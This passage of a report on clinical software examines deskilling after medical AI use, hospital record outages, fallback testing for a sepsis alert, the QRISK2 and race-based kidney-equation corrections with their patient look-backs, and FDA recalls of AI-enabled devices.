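Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before. For the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% is still within the margin of error. The AI had not helped them, so they had little reason to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors benefited, but three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. They also had well over a year to improve between the first and last phases, which could hide some loss of skill. The trial had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

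Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the first days of a suspension would be the most dangerous, and staff would recover without retraining. Nobody has yet tested this directly.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline after a clinic introduced the technology. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a "reassuring signal", though doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

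Controlled experiments have mostly tested learners. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching a kidney wound on a model while AI showed them an expert's movements, and they still outperformed a control group in sessions without the guidance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises less encouraging experiments outside medicine. School pupils with unrestricted AI did better than a control group in maths practice but worse once they had to work alone. An AI tutor designed to guide them largely removed the harm. Programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

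A sepsis alert is more like the unrestricted chatbot than the stitching guide, because it gives the nurse an answer without teaching the signs of sepsis. The greater danger for a hospital may therefore be that new staff never learn the skill, rather than that experienced staff lose it. The studies of experienced endoscopists can't measure the effect on new staff.

### What outages show about fallbacks

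Hospitals rarely publish what happened after they switched off an AI tool, but their whole record systems go down fairly often. On April 23, 2025, Oracle Health engineers doing maintenance deleted storage connected to a key database, and hospitals owned by Community Health Systems lost access to their records for five days, according to NBC Miami's *Oracle engineers caused dayslong software outage at U.S. hospitals*. A company executive put the number of affected hospitals at 39 in Fierce Healthcare's *After accidental deletion brought down EHRs, CHS says hospitals' downtime nearly over*. Becker's Hospital Review's *The 45 CHS hospitals affected by the Oracle Health outage* based its higher count on an email sent to staff on the first day.

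The hospitals switched to paper, and the company said they maintained services with "no material impact". It said this on the day the system came back, before anyone could have reviewed the patients' care, and gave no figures on harm. The outage shows that dozens of hospitals could keep working for five days without their main software. They had downtime procedures and paper forms ready, which a hospital may well not have for a single risk score.

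The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was less well prepared when it began moving to an Oracle record system. The VA Office of Inspector General's *VA Needs to Strengthen Controls to Address Electronic Health Record System* (2024) counted 826 major incidents between October 2020 and March 2024, totaling 1,909 hours. Incidents that included a full outage accounted for about 93 of those hours. During most of the rest, the system was running but some function had failed, which is closer to what happens when a hospital suspends one tool.

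VA did not finalise a national downtime procedure until May 2024, more than three and a half years after the first site went live. Until then, each of the first five sites had to write its own, and three could give the auditors only drafts. Spokane told staff to scan their paper forms into the record afterwards, while Columbus told them to type in the vital signs, assessments and medicines. A doctor looking for a blood pressure reading from an outage would have to know which site took it to know where in the record to look.

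The backup viewer for patient records showed only the last seven days, which is of little use to an outpatient clinic whose patients come every few months. When an informatics officer in Columbus tried to demonstrate it to the auditors, the login failed, probably because nobody had updated the viewer. The officer said updating it was not worth the work.

A fallback must not depend on the faulty system. In March 2022, for example, staff at a Spokane hospital found that some charts contained other patients' notes and laboratory results. The hospital's director told everyone to stop using the record and to treat all electronic patient data as corrupted. A backup screen that copied those charts would have copied the errors too. For the same reason, a hospital that suspends a sepsis score needs vital signs taken at the bedside rather than a second score that uses the same faulty input.

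VA could not say how many patients the incidents had harmed, because it had no formal way to connect them with reports of harm. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a speaker said a dozen or more incidents had contributed to harm or a close call. The VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendations on downtime training and backup systems in August 2025, but its recommendation on connecting incidents to patient outcomes was still open in early 2026.

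### How much harm a sudden loss can do

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand payment, give the clearest measurements of harm. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?* identified 74 attacks on 163 US hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It used Medicare records to compare the attacked hospitals with others in the same state but a different local market. The abstract of the final version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38% among patients already admitted when an attack began. If 30 in every 1,000 such patients would normally die, that is 10 or 11 more deaths per 1,000.

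A cyberattack can take away a hospital's records, scans and some of its phones without warning. Losing one AI tool should do far less harm, but the problems with paper records are still relevant. The Hospitalist's *US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Impacted Patient Care* reports that after the 2024 attack on the Ascension health system, a nurse at a Wichita hospital nearly gave a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paper medication record was so confusing.

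Ordinary downtime is a fairer comparison. Harrison, Siwani and Pickering (2019) studied surgical patients over six years and found that those in hospital when the records system was down for more than an hour spent longer in the operating room and stayed longer afterwards, but were not significantly more likely to die within 30 days. Planning the outage doesn't remove the risk. Davis, in *Patient safety jeopardized by EHR downtime, JAMIA says*, describes 76 safety reports from three years of downtime, some of it scheduled, at one large health system. About half of the reports came from the laboratory.

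Hospitals commonly send patients elsewhere during a cyberattack, and the evidence on this fallback is mixed. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to neighbouring hospitals. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the rate of survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5%. When a vendor or model provider switches a tool off for every customer, the neighbouring hospitals may have lost it too.

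### Convenience, safety checks and staffing

Losing a note-writing tool is mostly an inconvenience. Doctors write their own notes and go home later, as they did a few years ago. There may also be a less obvious problem, since *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating these tools, raises the possibility that doctors think less critically about a visit when AI has already summarised it. If a clinic has used the saved time to book more patients, switching off the tool means cancelled appointments or hurried notes.

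When a hospital turns off a sepsis alert, staff have to check for sepsis another way. Some tools have also replaced a person. If a hospital uses AI in place of the second radiologist who used to read each mammogram, it may have nobody to do the second reading when the AI is off.

The invented hospital, whose numbers are all made up, shows how staffing cuts weaken hand scoring as a fallback. Scoring a patient by hand takes three minutes every four hours, or 18 minutes a day, so scoring all 250 inpatients takes 75 nursing hours a day. Introducing the alert frees all 75 hours, and over the next few years the hospital cuts some 12-hour nursing shifts. The last column uses the earlier figures of 15 harms per 1,000 admissions with full hand scoring and 20 with none, and assumes that harm falls in proportion to the number of patients scored.

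| Nursing shifts cut per day | Hours left for hand scoring | Patients nurses can score | Harm per 1,000 admissions with the alert off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 250 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 51 | 170 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 27 | 90 | 18.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 10 | 19.8 |

Keeping the faulty alert on caused a harm of 19. After four cuts, the hospital should still suspend it, though only by a narrow margin. After six, patients are safer with the faulty tool on. The hospital needs about 15 free nursing hours a day to justify suspension. It could do somewhat better by scoring the sickest patients first, if nurses can identify them without the alert. It could also keep a list of agency nurses, though other hospitals would be calling the same agencies if the vendor had switched the alert off everywhere.

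### Testing the fallback

A hospital can test its fallback by switching the tool off while nothing is wrong with it. The Polish trial is a good model because the AI switched off automatically on certain dates, and doctors could not keep it on for a difficult patient. The researchers considered this ethical because colonoscopy with and without AI are both routine care.

The hospital could test working without the sepsis alert on randomly chosen days, including nights and weekends, and tell staff at the start of the shift. An analyst would hide the alert but leave the score running. A nurse away from the wards would watch the hidden scores and step in if a patient with a high score had gone an hour without a review. This protects patients during the test and gives the hospital a list of people whom the tool flagged and the fallback missed.

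| Part of the fallback | What to measure | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Share of the day's 1,500 hand scores that nurses record on time | Blank forms, old forms, backup screens that reject passwords |
| People | Accuracy of a sample of scores; time from a high score to a doctor's review | Nurses record a high score and call nobody |
| Time | Overtime, late medicines, waiting times | The scores are complete but other work runs late |

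The hospital should also time how long it takes to switch the tool off and back on, and check whether anything else stops working, such as the waiting list for intensive-care beds. If nobody on the wards notices that the alert is gone, staff have probably been ignoring it, and they wouldn't notice if it failed by accident.

Patient outcomes are a poor measure for a short test. With 50 admissions a day, the invented hospital would expect about 0.7 late treatments a day with good hand scoring and one a day with no hand scoring. Telling those rates apart reliably would take about 145 days under each condition. Detecting even the larger Polish drop would take about 820 colonoscopies in each group. But the day's 1,500 hand scores can reveal a serious gap in a single shift.

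One day is still too short to show whether staff can keep up the extra work. They may manage on goodwill for a shift but fall behind by the second week, so an occasional test should last a week or more. The hospital should also take its first measurements before it introduces the tool. Otherwise it will have no baseline for comparison, just as a Polish clinic would have none without the 28.4% figure.

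Regular practice without AI, which experts quoted by The Decoder called for after the Polish study, is sensible but may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. Switch-off days may be better at revealing a loss of skill than at preventing one, so a poor result should lead to training and a repeat test.

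Some hospitals will rely on the tool too heavily to switch it off even for a day, as those that tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did. Such a hospital has no working fallback, but its staff can rehearse on old cases or in a simulation until they are ready for a live test.

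## Correcting a tool and tracing the patients it affected

Suspending a tool protects future patients but doesn't help those already assessed wrongly using it. Somebody still has to repair the fault, work out whom it affected and decide whether their treatment should change. Two well-documented cases concern QRISK2, the heart-risk calculator in British doctors' record software, and the equation that American laboratories use to estimate kidney function. Both tools are simple formulas with a few inputs, and almost every step would be harder with a learned model.

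### A correct formula with the wrong codes

QRISK2 estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. ClinRisk developed it, and TPP built it into its record system, SystmOne. Family doctors (GPs) could type in a patient's details or let SystmOne fill them in from the record.

The fault lay in how the calculator automatically filled in patients' details. British GPs record diagnoses as short codes. QRISK2 used a set called Read 2 and SystmOne used a different set called CTV3, so TPP had to translate one into the other. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the tool lacked some clinical codes before the company built it in, and that translation errors made the problem worse. If the translation misses one of the codes for an irregular heartbeat, the calculator treats a patient with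 that code as having a normal heartbeat, and the score comes out too low. The score comes out too high if a code is matched to a condition the patient doesn't have.

Doctors who cleared the form and typed everything in by hand got the right score, as did anyone who used the public version of QRISK2 online. ClinRisk's formula was sound, and the error came from the link TPP had built between ClinRisk's tool and its own record system. Hospital AI tools get their data through similar links. Anyone who suspected an error in QRISK2 could enter the same patient in both versions and compare the scores, but a hospital rarely has a second copy of a learned model to compare with the first.

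### Six weeks from report to repair

TPP identified the errors in April 2016, though some dated from 2009. It reported them to the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), which ran national data services for the NHS. Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reports that the MHRA learned of the fault on April 26 and wrote to practices on May 11. The fault could have affected an estimated 35% of practices.

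Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that GPs received a first list of affected patients on April 29. That list went back only to October 2015, so TPP had to extend the search by more than six years. The calculator stayed on for roughly two weeks after the MHRA heard of the fault, until TPP disabled it on the regulator's instructions. On June 9, 44 days after first hearing of the fault, the MHRA (2016) announced that it was fixed.

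GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the tool. The MHRA said it would investigate whether the tool should have stayed on for so long. It was right to do so, because suspending the tool caused doctors very little inconvenience. TPP's error message directed them to the public version, which used the same formula and needed only some extra typing.

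In the earlier sepsis example, the hospital had to be about 56% sure of a fault before switching to hand scoring. If it could switch to a public copy of the tool instead, and the extra typing raised a working tool's harm only from 10 to 10.5 per 1,000 admissions, it should suspend the built-in version once it was about 6% sure of a fault. By that standard, TPP should have disabled QRISK2 when the pop-ups first appeared.

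Few clinical AI tools could have such a simple fallback. A GP can type in the details QRISK2 needs during an appointment, and a decision about statins can usually wait a day. Epic's sepsis model updates its score several times an hour, so nurses couldn't keep up with entering the data by hand even if Epic put the model on a public website.

### How TPP made the patient lists

Geddes, in *In full*, a letter from NHS England to the affected practices, describes the review. TPP ran the repaired calculator on patients' records and compared the new scores with the old ones. It then listed the patients whose treatment might need to change. Guidance at the time recommended offering statins to people with a risk above 10% if changes in lifestyle were not enough, and blood-pressure drugs to people with mildly raised pressure and a risk above 20%. NHS England's clinical directors put the patients in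 this order:

| Priority | Current treatment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or higher |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | Statin | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, no drugs for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

The top group also included people whose old score was low but who had a condition that calls for statins regardless of score. TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. GPs could review most of them from their records, and TPP expected only a "handful" to need an appointment.

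Some patients had moved to practices that used other software. HSCIC traced them and sent each new practice the patient's NHS number, old score and new score. The United States has no national patient number, so an American hospital would find this step much harder.

The lists had a weakness, because TPP calculated the new scores from each patient's latest data. If a hypothetical patient scored 8% in 2010 and 12% in 2016, the increase might come from the mapping error or from the patient being six years older. The cause hardly matters for deciding whether to offer a statin now, and Geddes told practices to use the new score. But the new score doesn't show whether the patient should have had a statin in 2010. To find out, TPP would have needed to run the repaired formula on the patient's record as it stood in 2010.

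Patients already taking statins raised a different problem. The drug had lowered their cholesterol, and with it their score, so nobody could tell what they would have scored without it. NHS England suggested that doctors explain this uncertainty and offer a choice between staying on the drug and trying a period without it.

The review was designed to correct treatment, not to count past harm. None of the four groups is specifically for people who had a heart attack after the calculator wrongly classed them as low risk. The MHRA called the overall risk low, and tests suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small. Both statements are plausible, but neither shows how many people were harmed over seven years.

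### Race in the kidney estimate

The kidney case concerns a design fault. Doctors judge kidney function by how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring this directly is laborious, so laboratories calculate an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. A lower eGFR means worse function. From 1999, the common equations gave Black patients a higher eGFR than other patients with the same creatinine level, because Black Americans had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function.

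The 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement have the same form, where *C* is creatinine in mg/dL, *k* is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and ^ means "to the power of":

eGFR = *a* × min(*C*/*k*, 1)^*b* × max(*C*/*k*, 1)^*d* × *g*^age × adjustments

| | 2009 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 141 | 142 |
| *b*, women | −0.329 | −0.241 |
| *b*, men | −0.411 | −0.302 |
| *d* | −1.209 | −1.200 |
| *g* | 0.993 | 0.9938 |
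| Adjustment for women | × 1.018 | × 1.012 |
| Adjustment for Black patients | × 1.159 | none |

For a Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 1.5, *C*/*k* is 1.667, so the "min" term is 1 and drops out. The 2009 equation gives 141 × 0.539 × 0.704 × 1.159, or 62.0. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.542 × 0.733, or 56.4. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when the figure stays below 60 for three months, so if a second result three months later is similar, the man has a disease that the old equation would have missed.

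The change also affected everyone else's results. For a white man of the same age with the same creatinine, the result rises from 53.5 to 56.4. If his creatinine were 1.4, his result would rise from 58.2 to 61.2, and he would no longer meet the definition of kidney disease.

### Reaching the laboratories

On September 23, 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the new race-free equation for estimating kidney function. *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the committee that issues standard codes for laboratory results published new codes for the equation within days, though it usually needs at least six months. Separate codes help with a later look-back because a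 search can distinguish results from the new equation from older ones. The Foundation also updated its online calculator so doctors could use the new equation before their laboratory switched.

ARUP Laboratories, a testing company in Utah, reports that just over 30% of laboratories in a March 2022 survey had adopted the equation and another 32% planned to do so that year. ARUP switched that August. By 2023, the share had reached 65.8% in a College of American Pathologists survey (cited by Charles and colleagues). A newer national percentage is hard to find, but in October 2026 *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) still described adoption by health systems as uneven. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations had called for a nationwide move to race-free eGFR in decisions about medicines. A hospital can therefore change the figure on its laboratory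 reports while its pharmacists keep using another estimate.

The VA moved faster because it could order its laboratories to adopt the equation. In *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, List, Palevsky and colleagues (2023) report that the VA's Pittsburgh hospital adopted the equation within 30 days of its publication. The VA required all its other laboratories to follow by April 1, 2022, about six months after the recommendation.

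TPP repaired a calculator for 2,600 practices in about six weeks, while roughly a third of the surveyed American laboratories had not adopted a published equation after more than a year. This supports the argument that depending on one large vendor makes repair faster, but TPP's central control had also exposed all those practices to the same error.

### The case for keeping the old equation

Not everyone agrees that the old equation was faulty. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that developers had included race because it improved the prediction of measured kidney function, and that this holds whether race is a biological or a social category. Williams compares the average error of the two equations:

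| Average error of the estimate | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2021 equation | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Williams prefers separate equations for Black and other patients, and cites a projection that the change would remove the diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million adults who are not Black and give it to 434,000 Black adults. Oliver, Nee and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence*, found the same pattern when they applied equations with and without race to the records of 1.5 million adults in the US military health system. The number of Black adults with stage 3 to 5 kidney disease rose by 58.1%, from 4,147 to 6,556. The number of other adults with it fell by 30.4%, from 27,596 to 19,213, so about 3.5 of them lost the diagnosis for every Black adult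 who gained it.

Supporters of the change consider race too crude a proxy for biology. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) call the usual explanation, that Black people have more muscle, a misconception. Williams cites body scans from France in which differences in muscle accounted for nearly all of the gap in creatinine, though the samples were modest. Supporters also point out that overestimating kidney function delays treatment and referral, and that Black Americans have much higher rates of kidney failure.

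Williams is right that the new equation moved the error without removing it. For Black patients the error is about as large as before, but it now tends to bring care earlier instead of later. The error has grown for other patients and may delay their care. Wider use of a second blood test, cystatin C, would resolve much of the dispute. Charles and colleagues report that an equation that combines the two tests and does not use race is more accurate and leaves smaller differences between Black and other patients. Only 7.3% of laboratories in the 2023 survey had adopted it.

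Retraining a learned model to correct a fault may change every patient's score, including the scores of patients the fault didn't affect. The hospital then has to look for patients whose new scores move them to the wrong side of a threshold, as well as those the old model scored wrongly.

### Giving back time on the transplant list

The old equation also delayed kidney transplants. Candidates start building up waiting time, which moves them up the list, when their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. For a 50-year-old Black man, the 2009 equation gave an eGFR of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.83, and the 2021 equation gives it at about 3.56. A man whose kidneys were failing slowly could spend many months between those two values without earning waiting time.

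The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting list, banned race-based estimates for its purposes from July 27, 2022. A further rule, which took effect on January 5, 2023, required each transplant centre, within about a year, to tell all its kidney candidates about the rule, check which Black candidates would have qualified earlier, apply to correct their waiting times, and confirm in writing that it had done so.

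By January 3, 2024, the network had processed 14,701 corrections for 13,528 patients, according to the official count in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024). The median gain in credited waiting time was 1.7 years, a quarter of the corrected registrations gained more than 2.9 years, and the largest gain was 21 years. Of these patients, 2,867 later received a transplant, though some would have had one without the correction.

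HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) gives a later total of 21,119 candidates who had gained 51,061 years of waiting time by June 2025. The median gain was still 1.7 years, but the mean works out to 2.4 because a few people gained much more. The study it describes found that the rule was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates. The study compared rates before and after the rule, so other changes at the same time could account for part of the rise.

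Howell's figures also show that a fault can keep affecting people after it has been corrected. Of the registrations that gained waiting time, 4,438 (31%) were added to the list in 2023, after the network had banned the old equation. These patients' earlier results had come from the old equation, so their waiting time started too late even though their centre was now using the new one. A look-back covering only registrations made before the ban would have missed these patients.

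### Patients whose records nobody could find

All 230 active kidney centres confirmed that they had checked their lists and submitted every correction required. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues traced what this meant for the 274 Black patients whom the network had identified for review:

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Gained waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory result found | 104 |
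| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 104 patients without a qualifying result probably include some who never lost any time and others who had the right blood test at a clinic, an emergency department or a commercial laboratory whose records Northwestern could not see. Northwestern could use the new equation or the lower, "non-African American" figure that some laboratories had printed beside the higher one, but the blood test had to come from a narrow period. For the man of 50, that period is when his creatinine was between about 3.39 and 3.83. If nobody tested his blood then, or nobody can find the result, he gets no time back.

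The share of patients who gained time varied between centres. It was 40% at Northwestern, and Obayemi and colleagues cite two other centres where it was 26% and 54.3%. CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, reports that the national figure was 32% of Black candidates' listings. Differences between patients and in how thoroughly each centre searched may explain some of this variation. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* also reports that use of the corrections varied across centres and needs further work.

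The network later tried to make the searches more consistent. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, describes a proposal for each centre to write down which sources it will search, such as its own records, dialysis clinics and outside laboratories, and record what it found for each candidate. Centres would also have to tell every candidate whether they had found evidence, including those who had joined the list since January 2024. Several transplant hospitals objected to these retrospective notices, as did most of the network committees that commented, because the notices would take staff away from other work. The committee behind the proposal kept the notices but gave centres a year to send them. OPTN (2025) published the new wording, which requires a written protocol, and planned to review every centre's protocol within the first year.

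Obayemi and colleagues suggest appointing staff to help patients request old results, and giving patients a script for calling the clinics that tested them. This can work because another laboratory may still have a blood test on file. A hospital that has lost its own AI logs could not recover a sepsis score this way, because only the hospital or its vendor would have stored it.

### What a look-back needs

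A look-back compares what a tool produced with what it should have produced, then asks whether the difference affected the patient. The evidence for each step varies a good deal with the kind of tool:

| Evidence | QRISK2 | Transplant waiting time | AI-drafted notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool produced | Score in the patient's record | Old eGFR result, if the centre could find it | Original draft, if somebody kept it |
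| What it should have produced | Repaired formula, run on current data | Race-free estimate from an old blood test | Clinician's judgement, using a recording of the visit |
| When the fault applied | From 2009 | Whenever a laboratory used the old equation | While the faulty version was running |
| Whether it mattered | Score crossed a treatment threshold | Date on which eGFR reached 20 | Someone has to read later care |

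The invented hospital's sepsis alert shows why stored outputs matter. The faulty version ran for 92 days, during which the hospital had about 4,600 admissions. Reading all of those charts at 15 minutes each would take 1,150 hours. If the hospital could run a repaired version on the original data and list the patients whom only the repaired version would have flagged, it might need to read just 300 charts, which would take 75 hours.

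The hospital can't use its own alert log to trace the patients most at risk, because they had no alert. Only the vendor's raw scores show whether the tool rated them just below the threshold, rated them as healthy or failed to score them. If the repair takes 44 days, as it did for QRISK2, the vendor's 90-day deletion rule will have removed the scores from the first 46 of the 92 days before the repair is finished. The hospital should therefore ask the vendor to preserve the data on the day it suspects a fault, without waiting to confirm it.

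The hospital uses version records to identify which patients to include. This is hard even with a formula, as shown by TPP's first list, which started in October 2015. A learned model can change with each retraining, new threshold or change to its inputs, and every combination may produce different errors. Local training creates more versions, since each hospital that trained version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on its own patients has in effect a different model to keep and rerun.

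A hospital also needs to know which staff saw which scores. A wrong score that nobody opened probably did no harm, and neither did a QRISK2 score that a doctor had calculated by hand. If the log records that a nurse opened a sepsis score at 2 a.m., saw a low number and moved on to another patient, the reviewer has reason to examine the next few hours closely. Without that entry, the reviewer can see only that treatment was late.

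Rerunning the tool may not work at all with a language model. QRISK2 always gives the same score for the same inputs, but a language model can produce a different summary each time from the same record. An engineer who reruns it and gets a good summary has not shown that the doctor saw a good one. The hospital has to keep the original text, since even the version of the model that produced it can't reliably recreate it.

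### AI text that stays in the record

Switching off a sepsis alert stops the alerts, but switching off a note-writing tool leaves every note it has drafted in the record. Once a doctor signs a draft, it becomes part of the patient's medical history, and other staff may already have made decisions based on it. A hospital can't simply delete these notes, because it would also lose the true statements in them and the evidence of why people acted as they did. It can add a correction once it has found the error.

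The errors also spread. Suppose an AI tool drafts a note that wrongly lists diabetes. A colleague copies the sentence into a referral letter, a clerk adds a diabetes code to the record, and a risk calculator uses that code to raise the patient's score. Months later, another company's AI tool summarises the chart and lists diabetes again. Even if the hospital withdrew the first tool and deleted the sentence from the original note, the error would remain in the letter, the code, the risk score and the summary.

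The search is harder when doctors edit drafts before signing them, because the finished note usually doesn't show which words came from the model. Without the original draft, a reviewer can't tell whether the model produced a false finding or the doctor added it. Omissions are even harder to find because there is no wrong sentence to search for. To discover that a note left out a patient's mention of chest pain, for example, a reviewer needs a recording of the visit or the memory of someone who was there.

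Checking every note would be impractical. In a hypothetical health system whose doctors sign 1,000 AI-drafted notes a day, a faulty model that runs for 92 days would leave 92,000 notes. At ten minutes each, comparing them with recordings would take more than 15,000 hours, or over eight years of one person's work. If a smaller sample showed that the fault was confined to one kind of visit, 5% of the total, the review would shrink to 4,600 notes and about 770 hours. Either review is possible only if the health system has kept the recordings, which take up storage and contain a great deal of private conversation. Keeping a random sample of recordings from each kind of visit is a reasonable compromise, though the sample will reveal the pattern of errors but won't identify every affected patient.

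The transplant correction shows why hospitals should keep faulty AI text and mark it. The race-based results had delayed patients for years, but patients needed those results as proof to get that time back. If laboratories had overwritten them with new figures, many centres would have had nothing to submit. Each AI note needs a permanent label with the tool, the model version and the date, and the hospital should store the unedited draft separately. If the hospital later finds a fault, it can search for every note from that version and attach a visible warning, so that the next doctor checks important facts with the patient before relying on them.

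A warning in the hospital's own record won't reach copies already sent elsewhere. The NHS could send corrected heart-risk scores to the new practices of patients who had moved because HSCIC could trace them and it had to send only one number per patient. To correct a misleading note, somebody has to find out which clinics, insurers and other hospitals received it, and send each of them a correction that a person there will read.

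## What regulators can order and what recalls have achieved

TPP disabled QRISK2 because the MHRA told it to. The FDA has similar powers over medical devices in the United States, including software that counts as a device, but it rarely has to use them because manufacturers nearly always start recalls themselves. However, a recalled product can stay in use for years, and much of the AI in a hospital's record system is not legally a device.

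### How a US recall works

A company that finds a fault in its device starts a recall by correcting or removing the product and notifying the FDA. Under the rules in FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, it has ten working days to report any step it takes to reduce a risk to health, and it need not wait for the agency's reply before acting. The FDA then assesses the hazard and puts the recall in one of three classes:

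| Class | Harm from using the product |
|---|---|
| I | Reasonable chance of serious harm or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm |
| III | Harm unlikely |

A recall often leaves the product where it is. It can be a removal, which takes the device away, or a correction, which deals with the fault on site, for example with a repair, a new setting, a new label or closer monitoring of patients. Software recalls are nearly always corrections. FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* states that a recall "does not always mean that you must stop using the product". A hospital may therefore lawfully keep using a recalled tool while it waits for the repair, sometimes even in a Class I recall.

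Under the FDA's rules, the company has to notify its direct customers promptly. The notice should identify the product and the hazard, tell customers what to do, and give them an easy way to reply. Customers who have passed the product on should also pass on the warning. A hospital that doesn't know which model is inside a scanner depends on the scanner's maker to pass on a warning about that model.

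The company then checks whether customers received the letter and acted on it. Depending on the recall, it may contact all of them, 10%, 2% or none. For a sepsis alert used in 200 hospitals, a 2% check would mean contacting four. The recall stays "open" until the FDA decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts to correct or remove the product and has presumably done so. The FDA can then end the recall even if nobody has counted the patients harmed.

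If a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death and its maker refuses to act, the FDA can order the company to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using it. The company can ask for a hearing, and the FDA may later order a recall as well. The agency has rarely used this power. That may be because companies know they would probably lose, or because the FDA seldom pushes a company that disagrees.

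### Two studies of recalled AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Each event pairs one recall number with one device, so a single fault in four models can count as four events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 events, and delays or loss of function for 44.

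About 43% of the recall events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly double the rate for comparable devices of all kinds. That share is inflated because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But the study also estimated the time to first recall, adjusting for the devices' different ages, and first recalls were still most common in the first year. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in that year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that.

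Lee and colleagues blame a lack of testing. Nearly all of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a trial on patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and most recalls involved such devices. Tinglong Dai, who led the study, suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA might revoke a clearance after five years if the company still had no public evidence that the device works.

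Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch devices too fast. Another possible explanation is that big companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people could notice a fault.

When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls (59%) were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. These figures are worrying but hard to interpret. A recall that began a month before the study ended counts as open just like one from 2020, and a recall can stay open after most customers have the fix. The share of recalls from before 2022 that had finished would be a better measure, but Lee and colleagues do not give it.

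A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within 458 days of authorisation. Lee and colleagues found 17 more recalled devices in a slightly larger sample, so even the basic count seems to depend on how researchers match devices to recalls.

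Ren and colleagues estimated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly companies recall one group of devices with how quickly they recall another. The intervals are the ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the true ratio, according to their model:

| Group compared | Recalled | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software combined with hardware, against software alone | 29 of 239, against 14 of 664 | 4.45 | 1.92 to 10.66 |
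| Safety notice in Europe only, against no safety report | 7 of 25, against 22 of 826 | 4.28 | 1.01 to 13.10 |
| Reported problem with how people used the device, against none | 12 of 31, against 31 of 872 | 3.33 | 0.97 to 10.71 |
| No information about a clinical study, against a reported study | 13 of 180, against 13 of 505 | 1.39 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

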